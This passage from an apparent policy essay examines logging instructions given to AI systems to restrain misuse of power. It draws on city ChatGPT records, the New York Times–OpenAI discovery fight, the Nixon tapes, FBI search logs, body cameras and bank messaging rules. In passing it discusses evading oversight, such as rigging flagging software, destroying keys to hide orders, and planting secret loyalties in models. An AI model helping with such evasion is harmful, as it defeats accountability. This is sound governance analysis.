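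*Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of chat logs that journalists obtained from cities in Washington State, mostly Bellingham and Everett. Most of the city staff's chats were mundane, such as fixing code or softening the tone of an email. Others showed how much officials relied on the chatbot. From a three-sentence prompt, ChatGPT wrote the entire letter that Everett's mayor sent to a member of Congress in support of a drone bill. The cities redacted some chats, including ones with computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation.

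The request produced no chats from any elected official. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used both ChatGPT and Claude for work, but said the chats were not saved because she wasn't logged in. She considered the work "transitory" and now makes sure to log in. Some of the employees' logs end with the question "How do I export my ChatGPT history?" This suggests the cities relied on employees to hand over their own records, and an employee with something to hide could have deleted a conversation first.

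KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes logs in which a Bellingham staff member asked ChatGPT to write requirements for a large city contract that would "favor" a software company called VertexOne. VertexOne's bid was $1 million higher than the second-ranked company's, according to My Bellingham Now. The city opened an independent investigation. A specialist in procurement fraud called the exchanges a "major red flag", but the messages KNKX obtained gave no sign of a financial motive, and Lund said there appeared to be more context than the records showed.

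This is the best example so far of a prompt log exposing a possibly improper request by an official. A reader might have thought the finished requirements merely demanding, but the official had stated their purpose in the prompt. Yet an agency could delete such a prompt as an intermediary record under the federal guidance. Washington State's rules aren't reliably stricter. The State Archivist suggests that prompts could be public records, but JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* advises that prompts probably don't need to be kept on their own.

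Cities can fix some of this when they buy the software. Seattle requires every AI product it approves to support the export of all prompts and outputs, according to MRSC, which advises local governments in the state. This is nearly the opposite of a zero data retention contract, because it ensures the city can get a full copy. Chats outside an approved account need a different rule. According to American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, the court order on White House records bars staff from sending official records by disappearing messages unless they copy them to an official account. The same rule, applied to chatbots, would have covered the mayor's missing chats.

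### Secrecy, speed in war and candid advice

If a log of what military commanders asked an AI system leaked, it could reveal targets, sources and gaps in what they knew. This is a good reason not to publish the log or store every agency's entries in one place, but it doesn't justify having no log, because armed forces already keep secret records. An agency could keep the text on its classified network and send only hashes to a witness in another branch of government. It would have to send them at fixed intervals, since a sudden rise in their number could reveal that an operation was under way.

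Speed is a stronger objection to approval in advance than to logging. The Aegis system described earlier added a median of about 8 milliseconds to each tool call, which hardly matters even in combat, while waiting for a judge would cause a serious delay. Logging is harder on a vehicle or drone that has lost its connection. Soldiers could die if the model had to stop until a distant log confirmed each entry, so such a system would have to store entries itself and send them later. Whoever controlled it could try to tamper with the entries before they were sent. Forethought accepts that some rules could slow adoption, and favours those that add protection without reducing capability much, since a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

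Candour is harder to protect when the principal is a government. The Trump administration argues that preserving every record burdens the White House and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. Officials may be just as reluctant to ask an AI system a basic question, or to explore an unpopular option, if they expect the conversation to be published. One Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT how to persuade the city to fund climate action, and it would be a loss if people stopped asking such questions. But later officials need to know what their predecessors did. John Bellinger, a legal adviser in George W. Bush's White House, told NPR that written documents are often the only record of what a president and a foreign leader said to each other.

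A logging law could keep officials' questions closed for years, as the Presidential Records Act does for the president's papers, and open their orders to overseers at once. An official who tells an agent to freeze a bank account is exercising power, and has a much weaker claim to privacy than one who asks about the law on freezing accounts. Some requests are hard to classify, such as the one in the Bellingham case, where the employee only asked for a draft. Requests for text that will determine who gets a contract, a benefit or a criminal charge should probably count as orders.

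### How cleared overseers could read what the public cannot

People with security clearances already examine secret government work, and they could do the same with instruction logs. A workable procedure might run like this:

1. The agency's servers record each instruction on the classified network, under the official's verified identity, and send a hash to the overseers.
2. Software flags entries that meet criteria set by law, such as an order to use military AI against people inside the country, or a change to a system prompt that removes a legal check.
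3. The flag goes straight to the overseers, without passing through the official's superiors.
4. Cleared staff read the entry in a secure room, along with the entries before and after it and a random sample of others.
5. If the order looks improper, they question the official and can take the case to someone with the power to stop it.
6. The public gets a yearly count of flags, findings and gaps in the log.

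No single reader of the logs suits every step. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, know the systems and the people, but they belong to the executive branch and the president can dismiss them. Judges are much harder to remove, and the FISA court already reviews secret material, including FBI searches of surveillance databases. But courts usually act only when someone brings a case, and a judge would need technical staff to make sense of thousands of log entries. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas and cut a budget. Its willingness to do so may depend on which party controls it, and Forethought expects more oversight when different parties control Congress and the presidency.

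The GAO could use its capacity to do much of the routine reading of flagged instructions. There would be a lot to read, because even accurate software would flag far more innocent instructions than improper ones. Sending the same flags to the GAO, a court and a bipartisan committee would make it harder for any one of them to hide a finding, but more people would be able to leak one.

FAI's point about incentives also applies to the flagging software. If the executive branch wrote the software's instructions or trained its model, officials could make it ignore their own orders, so the overseers would need to control and test it. The executive also decides who gets a clearance and what is classified, so the law would have to guarantee the overseers access without requiring the agency to approve each request. Someone inside the agency would still have to report it if the agency switched off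 the log or moved its work to an unlogged system. Forethought wants to reform the rules for national security whistleblowers, especially so that they can talk to Congress.

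## What does logging cost in privacy and confidentiality?

A log that records a powerful person's improper order may also hold what everyone else typed into the same system. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said people bring many private matters to ChatGPT, including personal finances, journalists' investigations, intimate letters to a partner and questions about immigration status. Few of these people could misuse a frontier model to seize power, but a log that covered everyone would expose their conversations too.

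### Whose secrets a log would hold

| People | What the log might hold | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Illness, money, relationships, legal worries | Disclosure in a lawsuit, theft |
| Company staff | Drafts, mistakes, complaints about managers | Surveillance by their employer, self-censorship |
| Leaders | Strategy, negotiations, lawyers' advice | Loss of trade secrets or legal privilege |
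| People named in prompts | Whatever someone else typed about them | Disclosure or theft of a record they don't know exists |

People named in prompts have the least say in logging, because they never chose to use the system. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that drafts doctors' notes after each visit. If patients later miss follow-up tests, investigators need to know which version was running, its settings, and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few changes. They could learn this without reading any patient's notes. Investigators of an improper order to an AI system usually need the exact wording of the request, so they have less room to protect people's privacy.

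An archive of prompts is also worth stealing. Polymer, a data security company, reports that a hacker claimed to have taken every message between users and OmniGPT, a service that offers several companies' AI models. The hacker said the messages included passwords and access keys. If an AI company's instruction log were stolen, a rival could learn which experiments had failed.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which users accuse OpenAI of letting people at outside companies review their conversations without their consent.

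In American law, clients who share a lawyer's confidential advice with an outsider can lose the privilege that keeps it out of court. If a chief executive asked an AI system to summarise such advice, the advice would enter the log, where an outside auditor might read it. The company would want a lawyer to remove privileged entries before an audit. A lawyer who worked for the chief executive could easily remove an improper order as well, so an independent lawyer should review the log instead.

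### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would normally have erased. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), quote the order as covering "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Until then, OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

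OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to most companies that used its models through the API. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI never stored. Someone who had deleted a chat about an illness thus lost the privacy that large customers with stronger terms kept.

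Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* describes an order that ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. TechRound reports that the company also had to preserve data linked to more than 90 websites the publishers had flagged.

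By then the two sides were also arguing over older conversations, which OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), these were randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024.

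OpenAI wanted to search the sample, hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work, and describe the rest using classifiers, programs that label what a conversation is about. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were related to their work, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and refused to reconsider in December. Wang considered the other conversations relevant too, because they bore on OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes. Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January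 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than that of people who are wiretapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

In a letter to Wang, the publishers called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Whatever its motives, OpenAI was right that removing names does not make a conversation harmless. Its process removes contact details and identifying numbers but leaves in medical details, source code and trading strategies. It can also fail to hide who wrote the conversation. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The Times had so far avoided handing over its own staff's chat logs, for which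 it claimed reporters' privilege.

Redaction can also remove too much. On 15 December 2025, OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. An automated tool that redacted an instruction log as heavily could easily remove the name or phrase that shows an order is improper.

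In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say OpenAI had collected these conversations and removed identifying details for its own tests of whether ChatGPT repeated copyrighted text. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including more than a million chosen for the sample. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026)). In early November, both sides were waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI could win without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

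Users whose conversations entered the sample had no part in the case and no chance to object. An instruction log would attract similar demands from patent rivals, dismissed employees and divorcing spouses. A company can't prevent this by promising to use the log only for audits, because a court order overrides the promise. A law requiring logging could limit other uses, as American law does for census answers. But it would have to let courts use the log in cases about AI abuse, since otherwise nobody could use the log to prove that someone gave an improper order.

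### Searching staff messages for leakers

An employer can also use its records against its staff. OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to look for people who leak information. The original report, Palazzolo's *Source* in the technology news site The Information, relied on one unnamed person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the team gives a published article to the system, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files or channels that contain the leaked information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

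An instruction log would make such searches easier. Suppose the security engineer in the earlier example tells a journalist about the chief operating officer's edit to the system prompt, and the journalist's article quotes the edit. If only four people had opened the log entry for the edit, a record of who opened it would narrow the search to them. The engineer might also have asked the company's AI system whether the edit was legal, or asked it to help draft a complaint. The log would then identify the engineer as a possible whistleblower before they had decided to report anything.

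Laws against retaliation help only after it has happened, and California's new protections might not cover this engineer. A better defence is to keep the officer's allies from running the search. Someone outside management could keep the list of the log's readers and approve any search for an employee's name or the text of a news article. Staff also need an unlogged way to report wrongdoing. If those reports went to a person rather than an AI agent, executives couldn't use the channel to give unlogged orders.

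### Do people censor themselves when they are watched?

The best-known evidence comes from studies of what people read and searched for online after Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance in June 2013. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on how he measured the drop, and the longer trend also turned downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

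Neither study could show why people had stopped looking. Later in 2013, PEN America, a writers' organisation, asked more than 500 American writers whether surveillance had changed their behaviour. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of it, and 24 percent said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails. Those who answered may have been unusually worried about surveillance, so the Wikipedia figures are better evidence that behaviour changed.

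Surveillance by a manager may work differently from surveillance by a state. In Ethan Bernstein's field experiment at a Chinese mobile phone factory, workers hid useful shortcuts and spent effort on appearing to follow the rules whenever managers were watching. When curtains shielded some production lines from view, those lines' output rose by 10 to 15 percent.

None of this research measured how people instruct AI systems when their instructions are logged, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The log is meant to deter some requests, but it does harm when people also hold back legitimate ones. For example, researchers who stopped asking how a model might help build a weapon could miss a danger they were supposed to find. Like the factory workers, people might instead keep doing the same things out of sight, perhaps by moving their work to personal accounts. The company would then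 lose both the record and its control over the data.

### Erasing text from a log that nobody may alter

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased, but tamper-evident logs are designed to make deletions detectable.

The usual answer is to keep the text out of the hash chain:

1. The system encrypts each entry with its own key and stores the encrypted text separately.
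2. It puts only a hash of the encrypted text into the chain.
3. To erase the entry, the custodian destroys the key.
4. The chain still passes every check, but nobody can read the entry.

Hashing the encrypted text also stops outsiders from guessing a short message and checking the guess against its hash. The method fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup or if a reader has saved the text.

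Lawyers can dispute whether this counts as erasure. In 2018 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said that making data on a blockchain practically inaccessible comes close to the effects of erasure, but it didn't say the two were equivalent. The regulation also makes exceptions where the law requires a company to keep the data or where someone needs it for a legal claim. A law that required instruction logs would therefore give the custodian a much stronger legal case for keeping them than a voluntary policy would.

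Destroying keys is also an effective way to hide an order. An executive could ask to have an embarrassing instruction erased on the grounds that it contains personal data. Someone independent should therefore decide each request, and the log should record who destroyed which key, when and why. An auditor would then know that the instruction had existed and who gave it, but not what it said.

### Designs that record or reveal less

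*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, a Bloomberg Law article, suggests that OpenAI might have avoided its privacy problem by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. The simplest way for an instruction log to collect less is to record only the use of power. Full logging would begin when someone used a permission to change a model's training, edit a system prompt or run a helpful-only model. The rule would apply regardless of seniority, so it would cover a junior engineer who used one of these permissions but not a chief executive who asked a medical question.

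This would leave nearly all consumer conversations out of the log. It would also be compatible with OpenAI's plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI can't read them. But auditors would lose the record of any preparation. An executive could spend weeks asking a chatbot how to get round the board, and the log would begin only with the first order that used a special permission. The log would also miss a minister who misused an ordinary account.

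**Short retention** limits how much a thief or a court can obtain, but it also destroys evidence of problems that people are slow to notice. Anthropic didn't find its models' January intrusion until August, or their April intrusion until July. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the transcripts of both. A company could keep ordinary entries for a month and high-risk ones for several years, but someone would have to classify each entry before its importance was clear. Courts can also suspend deletion, as Wang did.

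**Aggregate analysis** lets a company study many conversations without people reading them. Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for doing this, in 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries and Claude describes each group. Clio drops groups that involve too few users, so that a description can't point to one person. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

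Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show, such as a network of accounts producing spam. It is a poor tool for catching an executive, because it drops groups below a minimum size, and an order that only one person would give falls into such a group. Lowering the minimum would reveal the order, but it would also expose everyone else with an unusual problem.

**Splitting the key** keeps the full text but prevents any one custodian from reading it alone. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a company can divide a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. Suppose the key is the number 12. The company picks two random numbers, here 5 and 7, and gives holder x the remainder after dividing this sum by 31:

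12 + 5x + 7x²

| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Board's audit committee | 1 | 24 |
| Outside auditor | 2 | 19 |
| Regulator | 3 | 28 |
| Staff representative | 4 | 20 |
| Retired judge | 5 | 26 |

The company then destroys its own copy of the key and the random numbers. The first three holders can recover the key with a fixed formula:

3 × 24 − 3 × 19 + 28 = 43, and 43 − 31 = 12

Other groups of three use different multipliers. If only the audit committee and the auditor cooperate, they can calculate only 3 × 24 − 3 × 19 = 15. The key is 15 plus the regulator's share, minus 31 if the total exceeds 30. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, so the key could be too, and they have learned nothing about it. They could still guess a key with only 31 possible values, but real keys are far too large to guess.

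Any three holders can open the log, but any three can also block access by refusing. The log stays readable if two shares are lost, but not if three are. Audits are also slower, because auditors must persuade three institutions before they can browse the text or follow a hunch. An AI monitor would have to read each instruction before the system encrypted it. The company should use a new key for each day or each investigation, since holders who rebuilt a single permanent key could read everything from then on.

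Recording who reads each log entry deters curious or malicious reviewers, because an auditor can later ask why someone opened a colleague's entries. It also preserves all the evidence about the people giving instructions. But an executive who could see the list of readers might learn from it that an investigation had begun. The list would also discourage staff from looking at entries without a formal reason, so an engineer who merely thought an order looked odd might not open it.

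## Have records restrained powerful people before?

The loss of privacy from a log is justified only if the log changes what powerful people do, or at least what happens to them afterwards. Nobody has yet tested whether logging instructions to AI systems does this. The closest evidence comes from older records: a president's tapes, the FBI's log of its own searches, police body cameras and bankers' messages.

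### The Nixon tapes

In February 1971 the Secret Service hid microphones in the Oval Office on President Richard Nixon's orders. It later installed recording equipment in his second office, on several telephones and at the presidential retreat at Camp David. Most of the recorders were voice-activated because Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, thought the president was too clumsy to work a switch. By July 1973 the system had recorded about 3,700 hours of conversation.

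Nixon knew that microphones recorded his conversations in the Oval Office, but they did not deter him. In June 1972, police caught burglars linked to his re-election campaign in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Six days later, the microphones recorded him approving a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to stop investigating. He regarded the tapes as his own property, and only a few aides and technicians knew they existed, so he had little reason to expect that anyone would use them against him.

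On 16 July 1973, a former aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed the taping system to a Senate committee. The special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, subpoenaed recordings of nine conversations. Nixon refused, lost in two courts, and in October ordered the Justice Department to dismiss Cox. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused, but the department's third-ranking official carried out the order. After a public outcry, Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes and accepted a new prosecutor.

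The White House then said that two of the nine conversations had never been recorded. The tape of a third, from three days after the break-in, had 18½ minutes of buzzing in place of a talk between Nixon and Haldeman. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said she might have erased about five minutes by accident. A panel of experts advising the court concluded that someone had made at least five separate erasures by operating the machine's controls by hand. Nobody has established who did it or recovered the sound. But Haldeman's handwritten notes of the meeting survived and show that the two men discussed Watergate. The White House also kept a diary of the president's meetings and calls, so prosecutors knew which conversations to ask for.

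In July 1974 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that Nixon had to surrender recordings of 64 more conversations. Within a week, a House committee approved three articles of impeachment, one of them for defying its subpoenas. The transcript of the conversation about the CIA came out on 5 August. Nixon's remaining support in Congress collapsed, and he left office four days later.

Nixon's White House tapes served as proof more than two years after the crime, and only because courts and Congress could compel him to release them. They also discouraged later presidents, who could choose whether to be recorded, from making similar recordings. None is known to have run a comparable system.

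### FBI searches for Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. This also brings in messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. FBI staff can search the stored messages for a particular American, using a name, phone number or email address. The law requires the FBI to record each of these searches, and those records are the closest existing parallel to an instruction log.

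The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes yearly counts. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reproduces the figures up to 2024, and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) adds the latest year. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
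|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number of searches has fallen by more than 99 percent since 2021, but that figure is misleading because one user's searches inflated the 2021 total. According to PCLOB, the federal privacy and civil liberties board, almost all of the searches in the first half of that year came from several large batches this user ran to find potential American victims of a Russian hacking campaign against infrastructure. From 2020 to 2022, the number still fell by 86 percent.

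Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) reported the first published figure for 2021, which was just under 3.4 million. ODNI later changed the counting method to remove duplicates, so part of any difference between that figure and a recent one comes from the change. The table uses the newer method throughout. An email address that ten agents search for a hundred times now counts once, so the figures understate how often agents searched. However, if a batch of 50 search terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50, which raises the figures.

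The steepest fall in searches came when the FBI changed a default setting. Until the summer of 2021, its systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out, so many agents searched it without meaning to. Once agents had to opt in, searches fell by 93 percent, from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second, by the old counting method. PCLOB notes that the end of the large batches also contributed, as did a new rule that a lawyer must approve any batch of 100 searches or more. Little of this drop can be evidence of deterrence, because agents can't be deterred from making searches they don't know they are making.

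Later rules were aimed at people's decisions:

- From late 2021, agents had to explain in their own words why a search for an American was justified, instead of picking a reason from a menu.
- From March 2022, the FBI's deputy director had to approve searches for politicians and journalists.
- From June 2023, repeated careless searches could cost agents their access.
- From September 2023, agents had to write the explanation before the search, and a lawyer had to approve every batch.
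- From April 2024, a new law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

The number of FBI searches for Americans fell by 90 percent in the year the new law took effect. The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be searching improperly on a wide scale, and that most remaining violations were mistakes such as typing errors. According to PCLOB, 98.66 percent of recorded searches for Americans followed the rules in the law's first year. But the Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* gives nearly the same figure for 2023, before the law, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the 2023 figure covers a sample of all searches. The law seems to have affected the number of searches more than the share that broke the rules.

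Much of the credit belongs to people outside the FBI who read the records of its searches. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review the searches and must report any violation they find to the FISA court, which has to approve the FBI's procedures every year. They found searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for people arrested during the protests of 2020, and for members of Congress. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the Constitution. Improper searches continued on a large scale for about three years after that ruling, so the court needed several attempts to curb them despite its power over the procedures.

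Several officials told the inspector general that they feared agents were now avoiding searches they should make. They mentioned "audit fatigue", and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". None of the agents interviewed admitted being reluctant themselves, and nobody has analysed why the numbers fell. The inspector general also relied on the division's judgements instead of checking individual searches, and covered only one year under the new law.

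### Searches that left no record

In August 2024 the National Security Division learned that the FBI had not been counting searches made with one of its tools. The inspector general's report describes the tool as an "advanced filter" in the FBI's main system that let agents choose from a list of people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. The FBI had not considered this a search, so the system didn't record each use or require agents to give a reason or get approval.

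The division decided that using the filter counted as a search, and had the FBI turn it off in early 2025. The FBI later restored it with recording turned on. The division thought most of the earlier uses were probably proper, because the filter only narrowed a search the agent had already made, but it had no records to check. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* correctly argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. The same is true of the compliance rate, which covers only the searches the FBI recorded. The drop in recorded searches may still be real, but nobody can say how much of it was offset by unrecorded uses of the filter.

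The problem may be wider. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FISA court issued an opinion in March 2026 that the government had not published by early December. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites newspaper reports that the FBI had been using another, similar filter and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools. The American Prospect (2026), relying on the *New York Times*, reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools. In a letter to colleagues, Senator Wyden (2026) said the opinion describes "serious abuses". Until the government releases the opinion, outsiders can't judge whether it describes deliberate searches for particular Americans or another failure to classify a tool correctly.

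Meanwhile, some of the overseers who read these records have become weaker. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that PCLOB, which should have five members, issued its latest findings without the three it needs for a quorum. The FBI has removed the senior post that led its internal audit office. Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, declined an interview with the inspector general. Agents had needed his approval to search for politicians and journalists. Searches in the sensitive categories, which also include religious figures, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that agents had greater operational need and knew the rules better, but said it had not formally studied the increase.

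The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026, but that surveillance can continue under existing court orders until they expire. In November, Congress was still debating whether to restore the law.

### Police body cameras

Body cameras provide better evidence on deterrence because researchers have assigned them at random. An early trial covering 988 shifts in Rialto, California, raised hopes because officers used force about half as often when they wore cameras.

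A much larger trial in Washington, DC, did not find the same effect. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Their results, published in 2019, showed small differences in use of force and civilian complaints that could easily have arisen by chance.

The cameras may still have had an effect. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so both groups may have behaved as if they were being filmed. The city's police had also overhauled their rules on the use of force years earlier, after a federal investigation, which may have left less for cameras to improve. But the trial is evidence against the idea that recording devices change behaviour wherever they are installed.

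Barak Ariel and colleagues looked for an explanation in ten trials across eight police forces. Together, these trials also showed no overall effect on the use of force. The experiment's rules required officers to record every encounter with the public and to announce that they were filming, but many officers chose when to switch the camera on. Where officers followed the rules, they used force 37 percent less than on shifts without cameras, and where they chose when to record, they used force 71 percent more.

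Those two figures come from a subgroup analysis, so they are weaker evidence than the trials themselves. The trials assigned cameras to shifts at random, but whether officers obeyed the rules was not random. Forces whose officers follow instructions about cameras may also be better at controlling violence. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if officers switched their cameras on mainly when an encounter was already turning violent. In a 2020 review of 30 studies, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that cameras had no consistent effect on force. They concluded that limiting officers' discretion over recording might reduce force, but that this still needed testing.

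For AI companies, the cautious lesson is to record every instruction by default. If executives could decide which of their sessions to log, they would probably log the ones they were happy to defend.

### Bankers and their private phones

American securities rules require brokers to keep copies of their business messages for at least three years. For decades, firms had to store electronic copies in a format that prevented anyone from rewriting or erasing them. Since 2023, firms have been able to use a system that keeps a record of every change instead. Firms must also supervise what their staff write, and many use software to search for suspicious phrases.

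Like Nixon, some currency traders incriminated themselves on a system they knew was recording them. Traders at rival banks coordinated their trades in chat rooms that their employers archived. In 2010, a Barclays employee wrote, "If you ain't cheating, you ain't trying." In 2015, four large banks pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency prices, and the archived chats were central evidence.

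Many bankers later did business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones that their firms did not archive. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, together fined JPMorgan $200 million for failing to keep such messages. The SEC found that managing directors and other supervisors had broken the rule they were supposed to enforce. In September 2022 the agencies announced fines of about $1.8 billion against other large firms. At Bank of America, the head of one trading desk had told traders to delete messages and use Signal, an encrypted app. By January 2025 the agencies had imposed more than $3 billion in penalties, and the SEC alone had charged more than 100 firms.

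These cases are useful because the offence was failing to keep the messages, so regulators didn't have to prove what the missing ones contained. A private message also leaves copies on at least two phones, so investigators could sometimes recover from one person what another had deleted.

The fines were large in total but modest for each firm. JPMorgan earned about $48 billion in 2021, so its $200 million penalty was about a day and a half of profit. Firms paid most of the penalties, although Morgan Stanley reportedly docked some employees' pay, in a few cases by more than $1 million. Two SEC commissioners questioned whether any firm could fully meet the standard the agency was enforcing. It is also unclear how much private messaging the fines stopped, because people who still do it have reason to hide it.

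### Conditions for a record to work

Automatic recording matters in all four cases. Nixon's recorders captured the conversation about the CIA because nobody had to decide to switch them on. The body-camera results suggest what can happen when the person under scrutiny decides whether to record. The FBI's filter shows that engineers can leave a whole category of actions out of an otherwise automatic log by classifying it as something else. An AI company could make the same mistake if it logged chats with agents but not edits to their configuration files.

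The case for a custodian outside the chain of command comes mostly from failures. Nixon's own staff had the tapes when somebody erased part of one. Banks relied on supervisors to keep messages, but those supervisors were sending them on private phones. The FBI also holds its own search records, but lawyers from outside the bureau read them and report to a court, which reduces the risk. None of the four cases tested a fully independent custodian, so its benefits are only a reasonable inference.

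Whoever reads the records also needs the power to act on them. The Supreme Court could order Nixon to release the tapes, the FISA court could reject the FBI's procedures, and the SEC could fine a bank. Google could make its browser reject a certificate authority's certificates. Police departments usually review little of their footage unless somebody complains or an incident leads to an inquiry, which may be one reason the cameras had so little effect in Washington.

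People most often evade record-keeping by using an easy unrecorded channel, as bankers did with just a phone. A rule against private channels helps if regulators punish breaches without having to prove a worse offence, but records restrain people better when they can't do the task through an unrecorded channel at all.

These four cases are well documented, but they are not a representative sample. Historians have much less to study where a leader destroyed the record early or never allowed one, so the surviving cases probably make records look more effective than they are.

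### Where the comparison with AI fails

Recording can be harder to evade at an AI company than at a bank. A trader can agree a deal on WhatsApp, and it works just as well as one made in a recorded chat. But an instruction sent on WhatsApp has no effect on a company's AI system until somebody enters it into that system. If the system accepts instructions only through software that logs them, as in the attested designs described earlier, anyone who wants to instruct it has to use that software or find another model.

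In other respects, restraining people with an instruction log would be harder, because human witnesses supplemented the older records. Butterfield revealed that the tapes existed, and Nixon's former lawyer John Dean had already described the cover-up to the Senate, so prosecutors had a good idea of what to look for. Haldeman's notes helped to fill the gap in the tapes. Police officers act in front of the public, who can complain or film them. When an executive gives an order to an AI agent, there may be no such witness, so investigators might not know there was anything to look for.

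Reviewers also still lack a clear rule for judging executives' requests to AI systems. An FBI search, by contrast, must have an authorised purpose, a specific factual basis and terms no broader than necessary, so a reviewer can check each search against those requirements. PCLOB says at least three people now review each recorded FBI search for an American. That is possible with 7,413 searches a year, but not with a million AI sessions a day.

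There may also be less time to act on records of AI misuse. Nixon resigned nearly 26 months after the Watergate break-in, and the FBI's improper searches continued for years after the court first objected. If an executive used an AI system to plant a secret loyalty, several generations of models could inherit it in that time.

The most important difference is rank. FBI agents, patrol officers and traders all have superiors who can discipline them, and the evidence that records changed anyone's behaviour comes from people in that position. Nixon was the only person in these cases who headed the organisation that held the record. The tapes did not deter him, and he gave them up only when other branches of government forced him to.

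## Can a log restrain the person who controls it?

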